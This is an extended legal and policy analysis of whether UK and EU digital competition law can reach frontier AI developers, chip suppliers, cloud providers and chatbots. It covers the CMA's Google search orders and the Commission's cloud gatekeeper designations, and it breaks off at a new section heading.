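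A developer might also meet the revenue test on its UK sales alone. The UK threshold is 4% of the worldwide one, so a developer that earns more than 4% of its revenue in the UK will reach the UK threshold first. A developer that belongs to a large group can meet the test immediately, because the CMA would count the whole group's revenue. Google DeepMind, for example, would meet it through Alphabet's revenue.

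Size is therefore at most a temporary obstacle for the leading developers. The CMA would have much more trouble with entrenchment.

### Can power be entrenched when the lead keeps changing?

One argument against designating an AI developer is that its position is less secure than Google's was in search. When the CMA designated Google, its search engine had faced no serious rival among traditional search engines for at least fifteen years. ChatGPT is only four years old, and in that time at least four developers have had a plausible claim to the best model. Open-weight models follow about four months behind the leaders. The CMA would have to judge the developer's power over at least the next five years, which is more than ten times as long as that lead.

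Customers who reach models through an API can also leave fairly easily. Many already use services that let them send each request to a different company's model. If a developer raised its prices or its models got worse, these customers could switch in an afternoon, at least for work that several models can do. The CMA has also called AI assistants a small, new and fast-changing sector, which a developer's lawyers would cite against designation.

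However, a company can lose first place in model rankings and keep its customers. Most people who use ChatGPT probably don't follow the rankings. They know the name, they have a history of conversations there, and the assistant may have learned their preferences. A business that has built a developer's model into its systems has to test a replacement before relying on it. Nagle and Yue found that many customers could have saved money by switching but had not, which suggests that inertia is strong even among customers who are technically able to leave.

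The presence of several strong rivals would not necessarily prevent designation either. The CMA designated both Apple and Google in mobile platforms in October 2025, so it can find entrenched power in two competitors at once. In AI, the same four developers might lead for years while their ranking keeps changing. The CMA could not designate the group as a whole on that basis, because the Act requires it to show that a particular firm has entrenched power. But if each developer had customers who rarely left, the CMA might be able to designate them one by one.

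The Google decision also supports the case for designation, because the CMA refused to treat rapid change as proof that Google's power would not last. It looked at what would allow Google to survive the change. For a model developer, that might be its access to compute, data from its users, or an internal model that speeds up its research. But the CMA could point to fifteen years in which Google had survived every challenge, and no AI developer has a comparable record.

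The answer seems to depend on the product. Selling model access to software companies would probably fail the test today, because these buyers have several suppliers and know how to compare them. A consumer assistant such as ChatGPT is more likely to pass. The CMA would want evidence that users stayed with the assistant, ideally for several years, even when a rival was clearly better or cheaper. By the time the CMA has such evidence, the company's power may be difficult to undo, but if it acts earlier, it may place a five-year designation on a company that a rival is about to overtake.

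In the Microsoft case, Microsoft cites the enormous audiences of ChatGPT and Gemini to show that its own power is not entrenched. A regulator investigating OpenAI could cite ChatGPT's audience as evidence of OpenAI's size. But the Anonymous Provider of AI Services says in the same case that AI companies depend on Microsoft to reach office workers. If that is right, it would help an AI developer argue that its own position is less secure than it looks.

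### Selling chips

Nvidia would be a much easier case on market power than any model developer, because it has about 90% of sales of the main type of AI chip. Its turnover is also far above the £25 billion threshold. But it is doubtful whether selling chips is a digital activity, because a chip is a physical object, and selling one is neither a service provided over the internet nor the provision of digital content.

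The CMA would have to rely on the last part of the definition, which covers any other activity carried out "for the purposes of" an internet service or digital content. Cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips to provide internet services, and the definition doesn't require the same firm to carry out both activities. On this reading, chip sales would be covered, but sales of electricity, cooling equipment and concrete to data centres might be too, and it is hard to believe that Parliament meant to include those. A court might well prefer a narrower reading, in which a firm's supporting activities count only if they serve its own digital products.

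Nvidia also supplies software that developers use to program its chips. This is digital content, so the CMA could try to designate Nvidia for the software and treat chips and software as a single activity. But the CMA can combine only activities that are already digital activities, so the chips would still have to qualify, and it seems more natural to say that Nvidia provides the software to sell chips than the reverse.

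Renting out computing power may count as a digital activity, because the customer reaches the chips over the internet. The Act could therefore cover a chip when a cloud company rents it out but not when Nvidia sells it. It probably also covers Google's specialised AI chips, to the extent that Google designs them for its own cloud and search services. To address Nvidia's power over chips directly, the CMA would be safer using the prohibition on abuse of dominance in the Competition Act 1998, which isn't limited to digital activities.

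### Models that stay inside the company

The CMA may be able to regulate a model that a developer uses only internally, but only through a product that the model supports. A model that writes code for the developer's public chatbot, or helps to train the next model the developer will sell, arguably fits the definition in this way. A model that the developer used only to trade shares or look for military secrets would be much harder to include.

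Even where the definition fits, the CMA would have to show entrenched market power in the product itself. If OpenAI had strategic market status for ChatGPT, the CMA could argue that the internal work behind it was part of the same activity. But if ChatGPT failed the test, it is difficult to see how the CMA could designate OpenAI for a model that nobody outside the company could use.

Small releases are easier to bring under the regime than wholly internal use. Giving a model to a few chosen companies over the internet is a digital activity, even if they get it free. A handful of British users might not be a "significant number", but the developer could still have the required UK link if it did business in the UK in connection with the release, or if the release was likely to have a large and immediate effect on British trade.

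The turnover condition creates a further gap. A research company could raise billions of pounds and build the most capable model in the world without selling anything. Investment does not count as turnover, so the CMA could not designate the company unless it belonged to a group with large sales. If Alphabet built the same model, it would already meet the turnover condition because of Google's advertising revenue.

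## What can a firm with strategic market status be ordered to do?

Once the CMA has designated a firm, it can impose a conduct requirement only for one of three aims, and only if the requirement belongs to one of 13 types that Parliament has listed. By the end of June 2026 it had imposed three requirements, all covering Google's search engine, and these are the best guide to what it might require of an AI developer.

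### Aims, types and penalties

The three aims come from the 2024 Act of the UK Parliament. "Fair dealing" means the firm treats users of the designated activity fairly and deals with them on reasonable terms. "Open choices" means users can choose freely and easily between the firm's services and those of other companies. "Trust and transparency" means users have the information they need to understand the service and decide whether and how to use it. All three cover potential users as well as existing ones.

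Five of the permitted types oblige a firm to do something: trade on fair and reasonable terms, handle complaints effectively, give clear information, give explanations and notice before important changes, and present options and default settings fairly. The other eight let the CMA stop a firm from doing something, such as discriminating between users, favouring its own products, tying one product to another, using data unfairly or restricting interoperability (the ability of different companies' products to work together).

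One of the eight types of requirement lets the CMA stop a firm from running another activity in a way that is likely to materially increase its power in the designated one. The Gemini assistant is outside Google's search designation, but the CMA could use this type if Google ran Gemini in a way that shielded its search engine from competition. If Google instead used its power in search to win customers for Gemini, the CMA would need another type, such as those on tying and self-preference.

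To impose a requirement, the CMA must also consider it proportionate to its purpose, take account of the likely benefits to consumers and consult the public. If it later suspects a breach, it has six months to investigate. It must close the investigation if the firm shows that its conduct benefits users, that these benefits outweigh the harm to competition and could not be achieved without the conduct, that the conduct is proportionate to the benefits, and that effective competition remains. This exemption is fairly narrow because the firm must meet every condition.

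The maximum fine is 10% of the group's worldwide turnover, which would be £2.5 billion for a developer that had just reached the £25 billion threshold. Firms can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. The tribunal can reconsider a fine in full, but it reviews most other decisions only on judicial review grounds, such as legal error or unfair procedure. The narrower review should make appeals quicker than in the EU, where Google's appeal over Android took eight years.

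A pro-competition intervention gives the CMA more freedom. The CMA first has to investigate, normally for up to nine months, and find that something about the designated activity is harming competition. It can then make an order that falls outside the list of 13 types and extends beyond the designated activity. It can try a measure on some of the firm's users first. The range of possible orders is the same as under the CMA's older powers over markets, which include making a company sell part of its business. In principle, the CMA could break up a designated firm, but it would have to show that this was proportionate, and a milder remedy would usually be easier to defend.

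### The publisher opt-out

The first order, of 3 June 2026, covers the web pages that Google collects for its search engine. Google can use these pages to train AI models and for "grounding", in which a model draws on retrieved pages while writing an answer. Publishers complained that they had too little control over either use, and few can do without appearing in Google's search results.

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from both uses in AI Overviews, AI Mode, Gemini and Google's other AI products. Google must also credit sources clearly in search, explain how it uses publishers' content and give publishers figures on how people engage with that content. It must not punish a publisher for opting out, for instance by ranking its pages lower in the ordinary results. Most of these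 duties took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding in search.

Google objected that controls over individual pages would force it to revisit websites constantly, and that letting publishers opt out of fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) could make its search rankings worse. The CMA replied in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) that it had seen no evidence of the extra visits and that Google could limit the risk to rankings. It kept the page-level controls and added a control over fine-tuning, which its January proposal had left out. However, Google does not have to remove material that its models have already learned from, and it may still use open datasets that contain withheld pages.

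Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, for search and for AI. The CMA thought that separate crawlers and the controls would be about equally effective, and chose the controls as the more proportionate option.

The order removes part of Google's advantage over other AI developers. A newspaper could already block another developer's crawler and offer to sell that developer a licence, but blocking Google's meant losing search traffic. It can now bargain with Google too, at least in theory, but some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews had become too prominent for them to opt out. Google complained that the order might restrict it more than its AI rivals. That is true, but those rivals don't control the country's main search engine.

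### Ranking and search history

Two more orders followed on 17 June. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) makes Google rank unpaid results by objective, non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. Google may not consider whether a website buys advertising, and must judge its own content by the same criteria as everyone else's. It must give 30 business days' notice of a change that websites can respond to, and 15 days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. If at least 50 publishers complain about a change within 30 business days, Google must notify the CMA.

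Google wanted an exemption for experiments with new and improved search features for up to six months after launch, with the right to extend it without the CMA's approval. The CMA granted a narrower exemption that covers only new features, requires approval for any extension beyond six months, and lifts only the duty to treat Google's own products and rivals' products alike. Six months is still a long time in AI, and Google could give a new AI feature a favourable position while people form habits around it, although the exemption allows only what is strictly necessary to work out how useful the feature is. The order helps AI companies whose websites appear in Google's results, but it doesn't help them build a better search engine.

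The other order concerns people's search histories. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to provide free tools for transferring a person's search data to another company if that person agrees. An AI assistant could use this history to learn a new customer's interests. Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) made some general objections to the January package, warning that some of the four proposals would be disproportionate and would harm Google's ability to innovate and invest in the UK. Google had less at stake on portability because it already offered such a tool voluntarily, as Shaping Competition in the Digital Age noted in its response to the CMA.

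A rival would have to persuade people one at a time to transfer their data, rather than receiving the records of millions of searches. KGI (2026), the Georgetown policy centre, argued that the January proposals would do little to give competing search services the data or distribution they needed.

### AI assistants on the choice screen

The fourth proposal would do more for distribution. The CMA (2026) wants people to choose a search service when they first use an Android phone or open Google's Chrome browser, with a reminder every year. It first consulted on this in January. A revised version, published on 23 September, would let AI assistants such as ChatGPT appear on the choice screen if they met certain criteria, including security requirements. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the screen would show up to 12 services, and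 that people could try one for at least a week before committing to it.

If more than 12 services qualified, the five most popular would appear on the choice screen with seven others picked at random, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). With 20 qualifying services, each of the 15 less popular ones would appear on just under half of screens. For the first six months, the CMA would measure popularity by downloads from Google's app store. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, objects that this favours AI apps that people download for purposes other than search.

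Google says AI assistants are outside the activity the CMA designated it for, and that they could push search engines off the screen and send publishers less traffic. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, also wanted assistants kept off the screen, at least until the CMA brought Gemini within the designation. OpenAI (2026) had argued in March that ChatGPT works much like AI Overviews and AI Mode, both of which the CMA already treats as search. OpenAI also objects to letting Google decide which of its competitors qualify.

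Google is right that the CMA would be inconsistent in treating ChatGPT as a search service for the screen while leaving Gemini outside the search designation. But the aim of open choices refers to services that other companies provide, and doesn't require those companies to be in the same position as the designated firm. If people use ChatGPT instead of Google Search, the CMA has a good case for including it on the screen. The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026.

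For AI companies, this may be the most valuable of the four measures. The CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary* estimates that the January version would show a choice screen to an extra 15 to 35 million users, through Chrome on desktop computers and Apple devices. Much of the benefit might go to OpenAI, which already has the most popular assistant, so a rule that weakens Google's hold on search could strengthen another leading AI developer.

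### Possible rules for Microsoft

The ideas for Microsoft are less developed, because the CMA has not yet decided whether to designate it. One possible rule, suggested by AI companies' complaints, would let a rival assistant use a customer's emails, documents and meetings on the same terms as Copilot, if the customer agreed. This would fit the types of requirement that cover interoperability and self-preference.

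The CMA could also require Microsoft to let customers choose which assistant appears in Word or Outlook, or to sell its office software without Copilot Chat. Both would fall under the types of requirement that deal with default settings and tying. A rule on fair and reasonable terms could limit what Microsoft charges for connecting a rival's AI to customers' material.

These measures would help AI rivals more directly than most of the Google orders, because an office assistant needs access to the customer's files to be useful. Microsoft could reasonably object that every new connection is another way for confidential information to leak. The CMA might respond by letting Microsoft set security standards, provided it held Copilot to equivalent standards.

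### Seventeen months to the first order

The Google case took 17 months to produce an order, and almost two years to produce one that was in force.

| Date | Step in the Google search case | Months since opening |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CMA opens the investigation | 0 |
| June 2025 | CMA publishes a list of possible measures | 5 |
| October 2025 | CMA designates Google | 9 |
| January 2026 | CMA consults on four requirements | 12 |
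| June 2026 | CMA imposes three of them | 17 |
| September 2026 | CMA consults again on user choice | 20 |
| December 2026 | Most publisher duties take effect | 23 |
| March 2027 | Page-level controls are due | 26 |

Seventeen months is as long as xAI took to reach the top three model developers, and about four times the usual lead of closed models over open-weight ones. If the CMA opened a case because one developer had the best model, open-weight models could match it long before the first order.

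Product changes can affect a rule before the CMA imposes it, as happened with the choice screen. In May 2026, between the two consultations, Google put a newer Gemini model into its search engine and redesigned the search box. Rijo reports that the CMA cited these changes and the growing use of AI assistants as reasons to consult again.

A second case might go faster, because the Act lets the CMA consult on requirements and the designation at the same time. With Google, the CMA waited more than three months after the designation before it consulted on any requirements. If it took as long with Microsoft as with Google, a February designation would lead to a first order in about October 2027, and most of the order's duties would take effect around April 2028.

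A rule that takes a long time to introduce can still be useful if it covers lasting behaviour and doesn't depend on a particular product. The publisher order requires Google to update its controls as its AI services change, and the fair-ranking order applies to new AI features in search as Google adds them. A rule about how a model developer treats its customers could likewise outlast several generations of models.

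### Growth and voluntary commitments

The CMA has been using its new powers under government pressure to support growth. In January 2025, a week after it opened the Google case, ministers replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. That May, the government issued a "strategic steer", a statement of its priorities for the regulator, which stressed growth and investment. We can't tell how much this pressure changed the Google orders, because the Act already requires the orders to be proportionate.

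The CMA chose a gentler method for mobile platforms. According to Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*, the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google on 10 February 2026, four months after designating them. The companies promised to be more open about how they review and rank apps and how they use developers' data. Apple also agreed to a process for developers to request access to features of its operating systems.

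The Act has its own procedure for binding commitments, but a firm can offer them only during an investigation into a suspected breach or a possible pro-competition intervention. The February commitments came before the CMA had imposed any conduct requirement, so there was none to breach. They came four months before the first order on Google search, but if a company breaks a voluntary promise, the CMA may then have to start writing a requirement. Voluntary commitments would probably work better for a developer's notice periods than for a change that would lose it a lot of business.

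### A requirement for a model developer

Suppose that the CMA had designated a developer for "providing general-purpose AI models to businesses", and feared that it would cut off customers that competed with it. It might impose a requirement like this imaginary one:

> 1. The developer must not refuse or restrict a customer's access to a model it offers through its API, or charge the customer more for that access, because the customer competes with the developer.
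> 2. The developer must give a customer 30 business days' notice, with reasons, before ending or substantially reducing the customer's access.
> 3. Paragraph 2 does not apply if immediate action is necessary to prevent serious misuse or protect security. In that case, the developer must give its reasons within five business days.
> 4. The developer must provide an effective way for customers to challenge these decisions.

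The requirement clearly serves the aim of fair dealing. Paragraph 1 fits the type of requirement that covers discrimination, and paragraph 4 fits the type that covers complaints. The fair-ranking order imposed on Google is a useful precedent because it includes a way to settle disputes with publishers that Google has manually removed from its search index.

The notice period is less secure, because the relevant type of requirement covers notice of changes "in relation to the relevant digital activity", and the developer could argue that this means changes to the service as a whole, not a decision about one customer. The CMA could avoid this argument by relying on its power to require fair and reasonable terms, and ordering the developer to put the notice period in its contracts.

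To show that the rule was proportionate, the CMA would need evidence that customers who compete with the developer faced a real risk of losing access. It would also have to decide what the developer should do when computing power was short. The draft stops the developer from treating these customers worse than others, but it doesn't stop the developer from serving its own products first. The CMA could ban that under the type of requirement that covers self-preference, but this would burden the developer much more.

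The draft doesn't set a price either. If the developer broke a requirement to trade on fair terms, the CMA could make an order in response. If the developer then broke that order by failing to agree a fair price, the CMA could ask both sides for a final offer and choose one. Each side would have a reason to make a moderate offer, because the CMA could not choose a price in between. This is a last resort for cases that the CMA can't resolve in reasonable time with its other powers, so a small AI company might run out of money before the CMA used it.

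Paragraph 3 includes a security exception because the Act's own exemption is a poor fit for security. That exemption counts benefits to users or potential users of the service. If the developer cuts off a customer that is using its model to attack hospitals, the main benefit goes to hospitals and their patients. A court might count them as potential users, but writing the exception into the rule is safer. The developer might then describe every unwelcome competitor as a security risk, so the draft requires it to give reasons that the customer can challenge.

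### Could a requirement make developers disclose safety tests?

The aim of trust and transparency could support some duties to disclose safety information. A bank that wants to use a model for customer service needs to know how often the model invents facts and how easily an outsider can trick it into revealing confidential data. Test results for these faults would help the bank decide whether and how to use the model, which is close to the wording of the Act. The type of requirement on clear and relevant information would cover these results.

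The publisher order shows how such a duty might shrink during consultation. The CMA's draft guidance on the order referred to metrics on the factual accuracy of Google's AI answers, but the CMA later removed that reference. It accepted that the figures might be commercially sensitive and that Google would be at a disadvantage if it alone had to publish them, because nobody could compare them with other companies' results. It had also seen no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate than those of comparable services. Google still has to explain the steps it takes to measure and ensure accuracy.

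A designated developer would make the same objections to publishing its safety test results. The CMA would have a stronger case than it did against Google if customers used the results to choose a model. But a requirement applies to only one firm, so customers would still lack results for many of the alternatives. A duty to explain how the developer tests its models seems much more likely to survive these objections than a duty to publish the scores.

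The argument is also weaker for dangers that affect the customer less directly. A law firm that uses a model to draft contracts doesn't need to know whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. The public has a strong interest in knowing, but the aim concerns what users need to know about the service. The CMA could argue that a responsible customer would want to know, or that customers need to know because a dangerous model might suddenly be withdrawn from sale. Both arguments stretch the wording of the aim. A detailed disclosure might also help people who want to misuse the model.

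Even a successful disclosure rule would not oblige the developer to fix what the tests revealed. None of the 13 types is a general duty to make a product safe. A minister could add one with Parliament's approval, but the power to amend the list doesn't extend to the three aims, so the new type would still have to serve one of them. A pro-competition intervention wouldn't create such a duty either, since it has to address harm to competition. And if the developer keeps a model for its own staff, there are no outside users to inform.

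The CMA would have more room to include safety conditions in a rule about access. Its choice-screen proposal would admit only assistants that meet security requirements, and would require every service on the screen to credit publishers fairly, even though only Google has strategic market status. A requirement to supply a model could similarly be limited to customers that protect their accounts and allow monitoring for misuse. These conditions would make access safer but would not affect how the developer built or tested the model.

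## Does the EU's Digital Markets Act reach AI models and computing power?

The Digital Markets Act now covers some of the computing power behind frontier AI, because on 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their cloud services. The Act reaches AI models only indirectly, because a company can become a gatekeeper only for the kinds of service the Act lists, and AI models are not among them. To designate a product like ChatGPT, the Commission would have to classify it as a listed service, such as a search engine or a virtual assistant.

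### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The Act lists ten kinds of core platform service: online intermediation services (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising (Hausfeld, *Regulating artificial intelligence*).

Most gatekeepers qualify by meeting numerical thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), the company must have had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last financial year. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

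A company that passes these thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*). The company can argue that its service is not a gateway between businesses and their customers. By April 2026 the Commission had received 15 such arguments and accepted seven outright. It accepted Google's argument about Gmail, for instance, partly because email runs on open standards.

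The Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the thresholds if it investigates and finds that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, that its service is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users, and that its position is entrenched and durable. It considers factors such as network effects, how hard it is to switch to another service, and whether the company operates in several layers of the industry. The Commission designated Apple's iPad operating system this way in 2024.

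If a company's position is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, the Commission can designate it early and impose only some of the duties. As of April 2026, it had never done this. Some respondents to its consultation wanted it to look back over less than three years because AI services grow quickly. The CMA's test has the opposite difficulty because it requires a forecast of at least five years.

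### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

Cloud computing has been on the list from the start, but the large cloud companies told the Commission in 2023 that they did not meet the thresholds. They sell mostly to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. If an airline runs its booking website on Amazon Web Services (AWS), millions of travellers depend on AWS without dealing with it.

In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft's Azure under the route that doesn't depend on numerical thresholds. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* reports that the two are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. Many businesses rely on them to reach consumers, and proprietary technical features make it hard to switch providers. The Commission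 also found that large investments in AI services reinforce these advantages.

AI therefore supports the case for designation but isn't its basis. The Commission concluded that the established cloud companies were well placed to benefit from AI, much as the CMA reasoned about Google's search engine. It could instead have treated AI as a threat to them, given that SpaceX and Anthropic have just entered the cloud top ten. Market shares make the Commission's conclusion plausible. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together hold more than 70% of the European market, and European providers hold around 15%, according to *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations* (Stanciuc, 2026).

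Microsoft has complained that Google Cloud is not a gatekeeper, according to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026). The European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which welcomed the designations, also wants the Commission to investigate Google. Both have reasonable grounds where AI is concerned, because Google has been gaining cloud customers faster than Amazon and competes directly with model developers that rent its chips. Amazon says it will appeal against its designation, but the duties will apply during the appeal unless a court suspends them.

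Both companies have until June 2027 to comply, and the maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover. If they meet the deadline, the duties will be in force about 19 months after the Commission opened the investigations. The CMA took 23 months to reach the same stage in its search case, partly because it also had to write the rules.

### Which duties fit cloud computing?

Kirkwood identifies two duties that suit cloud services. Article 6(6) stops a gatekeeper from restricting users from switching between the software and services they access through its platform. This could help a business that rents computing power from Microsoft but wants to use another company's AI tools on it. Article 6(9) requires gatekeepers to let users transfer their data continuously and in real time, which makes it easier to leave.

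A third duty could matter more to AI developers. Open Markets Institute Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers* points to the ban on using commercial data that business customers generate. When a developer trains and runs its models on Azure, the capacity it uses reveals a good deal about its plans to Microsoft, which also builds models. The ban stops Microsoft from using that information to compete with the developer, unless the information is public.

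Other duties fit badly, because lawmakers wrote them with phones, shops and social networks in mind. The Act requires operating systems and messaging services, but not clouds, to work with rivals' products. The Open Markets Institute's statement suggests that the designations will bring interoperability between cloud providers. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, was more cautious on the day of the decision. Stanciuc quotes her as saying the Commission is still "checking" whether to extend the duty to clouds, so that customers could more easily use several at once.

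The rule against tying also has a gap. Article 5(8) stops a gatekeeper from making people sign up for one core platform service to use another. Office software and AI models are not core platform services, so the rule would not stop a cloud company from selling them only as a package with its computing power.

The Act requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to cloud services. This is its most important gap for AI developers, because none of its duties clearly forbids a cloud company from charging rival AI developers more or serving them last when chips are scarce.

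The Commission opened a third investigation in November 2025 into whether the Act's duties are adequate for cloud computing. It is looking at interoperability, businesses' access to data, bundling and one-sided contracts. The Commission may propose changes in its final report, which is due by May 2027, a few weeks before the AWS and Azure duties take effect. It can extend some existing duties to cloud services by a delegated act, which would be considerably quicker than passing a new law. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

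No such measure would reach Nvidia's main business, because selling chips does not fall under any of the ten categories. The EU's list leaves almost no room to dispute this, unlike the UK's definition of a digital activity, which leaves at least some.

### Why the Commission did not add generative AI

The Commission had to review the Act by May 2026, and it consulted specifically on AI. The staff paper divides the responses into three camps. Many respondents thought firmly enforcing the existing rules would deal with most problems. A large number wanted to change the Act, and some proposed a new category for AI models and chatbots. A few suggestions went much further, such as making gatekeepers hand over their models' weights. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and their allies, thought competition was strong and new rules would be premature.

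The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the Act was "fit for purpose" and needed no amendment for now. The duties had applied for only about two years, and the staff paper described AI as still maturing. The Commission also thought it could already do a lot about AI under the existing rules.

When a gatekeeper builds AI into a designated service, the duties for that service apply to the AI as well. For example, Google has to ensure that AI Overviews comply with the rules for its search engine. Microsoft has let people reassign the Copilot key on their keyboards to a different AI service. Stanciuc reports that the Commission has made Google give other companies' AI assistants access to Android, and give competing services access to its search data. Gatekeepers also need people's consent to combine their personal data from different services, which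 affects how gatekeepers build models. The Commission has discussed with them how this rule applies to training.

All these examples involve companies that were already gatekeepers. None of the duties apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither has a designated service. Even with gatekeepers, the Commission has sometimes used ordinary competition law instead, as it did when Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp.

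The Commission plans to use an existing category for independent chatbots. Its *DMA Review* says the Commission will assess whether certain AI services should count as virtual assistants. *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* (Crofts, 2026) reported in June 2026 that large technology companies were giving EU officials user numbers for their AI assistants. The Commission has a practical reason to prefer this approach, because adding a new category would require legislation, and the Act itself took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to the first duties for gatekeepers.

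### Is a chatbot a virtual assistant?

The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that can process "demands, tasks or questions" and that, based on these, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices." Chatbots clearly meet the first part of this definition, but whether they meet the second is disputed.

The law firm Hausfeld reports that some researchers think chatbots fall outside the definition. They argue that a chatbot mainly produces answers itself, whereas the drafters were thinking of Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, which play music from another service or turn on the lights. Hausfeld still thinks the Commission should test how far the Act extends to AI, and sees chatbots as a good place to start.

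The textual objection was stronger when chatbots only wrote text. ChatGPT now includes other companies' apps, which let people browse and buy products without leaving the conversation. That looks very much like providing access to other services, and the definition doesn't require this to be the software's main purpose. A court might still be reluctant to classify the whole product based on a secondary feature. But developers are adding more of these features, so the objection will probably keep weakening.

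This reading would not cover sales to companies that buy access to a model through an API and build their own products on it, since they are not using a virtual assistant in any ordinary sense. A developer could therefore be a gatekeeper for its chatbot but have no duties towards its API customers. An API might count as a cloud computing service, since it gives customers access to shared computing resources, but this seems a strained interpretation for a developer that rents its computers from Amazon.

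The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) has a more basic objection. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that the Act suits companies that own a platform and also compete with the businesses that use it, as Amazon does by selling its own goods in its marketplace. Many of the Act's duties stop such companies from favouring their own products. An AI assistant could become an important gateway without owning any of the services it recommends. ICLE also argues that network effects are weak in AI models, because one person gains little when another starts using the same model. Rules written now might discourage companies from experimenting before anyone knows what the market will look like, so ICLE would prefer a separate framework for AI.

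ICLE is right about network effects in models, but an assistant that hosts other companies' apps may have stronger ones, because apps attract users, who in turn attract more app developers. Some of the Act's duties would also be useful whether or not the AI developer competes with its business users. For example, people could switch assistants more easily if they could take their conversation history with them. A separate framework might suit AI better, but it would take years to pass. ICLE concedes that the Act's logic supports covering AI companies, since the Act exists because ordinary enforcement can come too late.

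### Could ChatGPT become a gatekeeper?

ChatGPT is already subject to the Digital Services Act, a demanding EU law on illegal content and risks to society. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine under the Act on 31 August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search feature each month. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers without searching.

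The Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act both use a threshold of 45 million monthly users, but for different purposes. In the Digital Services Act, it is meant to identify services large enough to harm public life, for instance by distorting elections or damaging people's mental health. From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess and reduce such risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Act won't require it to treat rivals fairly or help customers leave. Designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act would impose duties of that kind, but it would require evidence about OpenAI's finances, its business users and how long its position has lasted.

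The search designation makes a similar classification under the Digital Markets Act more likely, because the two laws define search engines in almost the same words. Although its EU turnover is too low, OpenAI would pass the financial test because investors value it at several times the €75 billion threshold. ChatGPT has 159.1 million monthly search users, more than three times the number required. It should also meet the threshold of 10,000 business users, because an annex to the Act counts the businesses whose websites are in a search engine's index as its business users.

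The three-year rule is the obstacle. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's current search feature only in late 2024. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that the feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU by October 2025. The first qualifying year could therefore be 2025 and the third 2027. OpenAI would then have to notify the Commission by about the end of February 2028. If the Commission took its full 45 working days to decide, the duties would start around November 2028.

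The Commission could designate ChatGPT slightly sooner without relying on the numerical thresholds. If it opened an investigation in January 2027 and took as long as it did with AWS and Azure, it would designate ChatGPT in February 2028, and the duties would start that August. It would have to show that OpenAI's position was entrenched, or at least soon would be. Google would make this harder to show, because OpenAI could point out that its search feature competes with Google's far more popular search engine. Designating OpenAI because its position would soon be entrenched would impose fewer duties, and seems a better match for a service growing this fast.

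If ChatGPT were classified as a virtual assistant, it might take longer to reach the threshold of 10,000 business users in the EU for three years in a row. The annex counts an assistant's business users as the developers who offer apps through it or make their software work with it, and OpenAI introduced apps in ChatGPT in late 2025. However, this classification would cover the way people use ChatGPT much better than one based on search, since many conversations involve no search.

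Anthropic would be harder to designate than OpenAI under either heading. It sells largely to other businesses, whose customers may never know they are using Claude. AWS and Azure did not meet the thresholds for much the same reason, but the Commission could still rely on the Act's cloud computing category. The Act has no such category for selling models to businesses.

A model that a developer keeps for its own staff is even further from the Act's reach. It has no end users or business users, so it can't be a gateway between them. The British provision for supporting activities might cover internal research, but the EU's list has no equivalent.

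### The public-security exemption

The Commission can exempt a gatekeeper from a particular duty under the Act on grounds of public health or public security, either on its own initiative or at the gatekeeper's request. This could matter if the Commission ever designated a company for a powerful AI service. The Commission must decide within three months of receiving a complete request, and it must review each exemption at least once a year. In urgent cases it can suspend the duty while it decides.

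The Digital Markets Act makes it harder for a developer to use security as an excuse for shutting out rivals, but it could also delay an urgently needed restriction. Suppose the Commission designated an AI assistant, and the duty to make it work with other companies' software would let outsiders use it to find and exploit flaws in hospital computers. The developer could ask for an exemption, but it would have to keep complying until the Commission suspended the duty or granted the request. In an ordinary competition case, the developer could restrict access first and offer security as an objective justification if the Commission challenged it.

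The exemption only removes a gatekeeper's duties. It doesn't let the Commission make a gatekeeper restrict a dangerous model, and a developer that isn't a gatekeeper doesn't need an exemption to withhold such a model.

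## When does the law force a firm to share what it owns?

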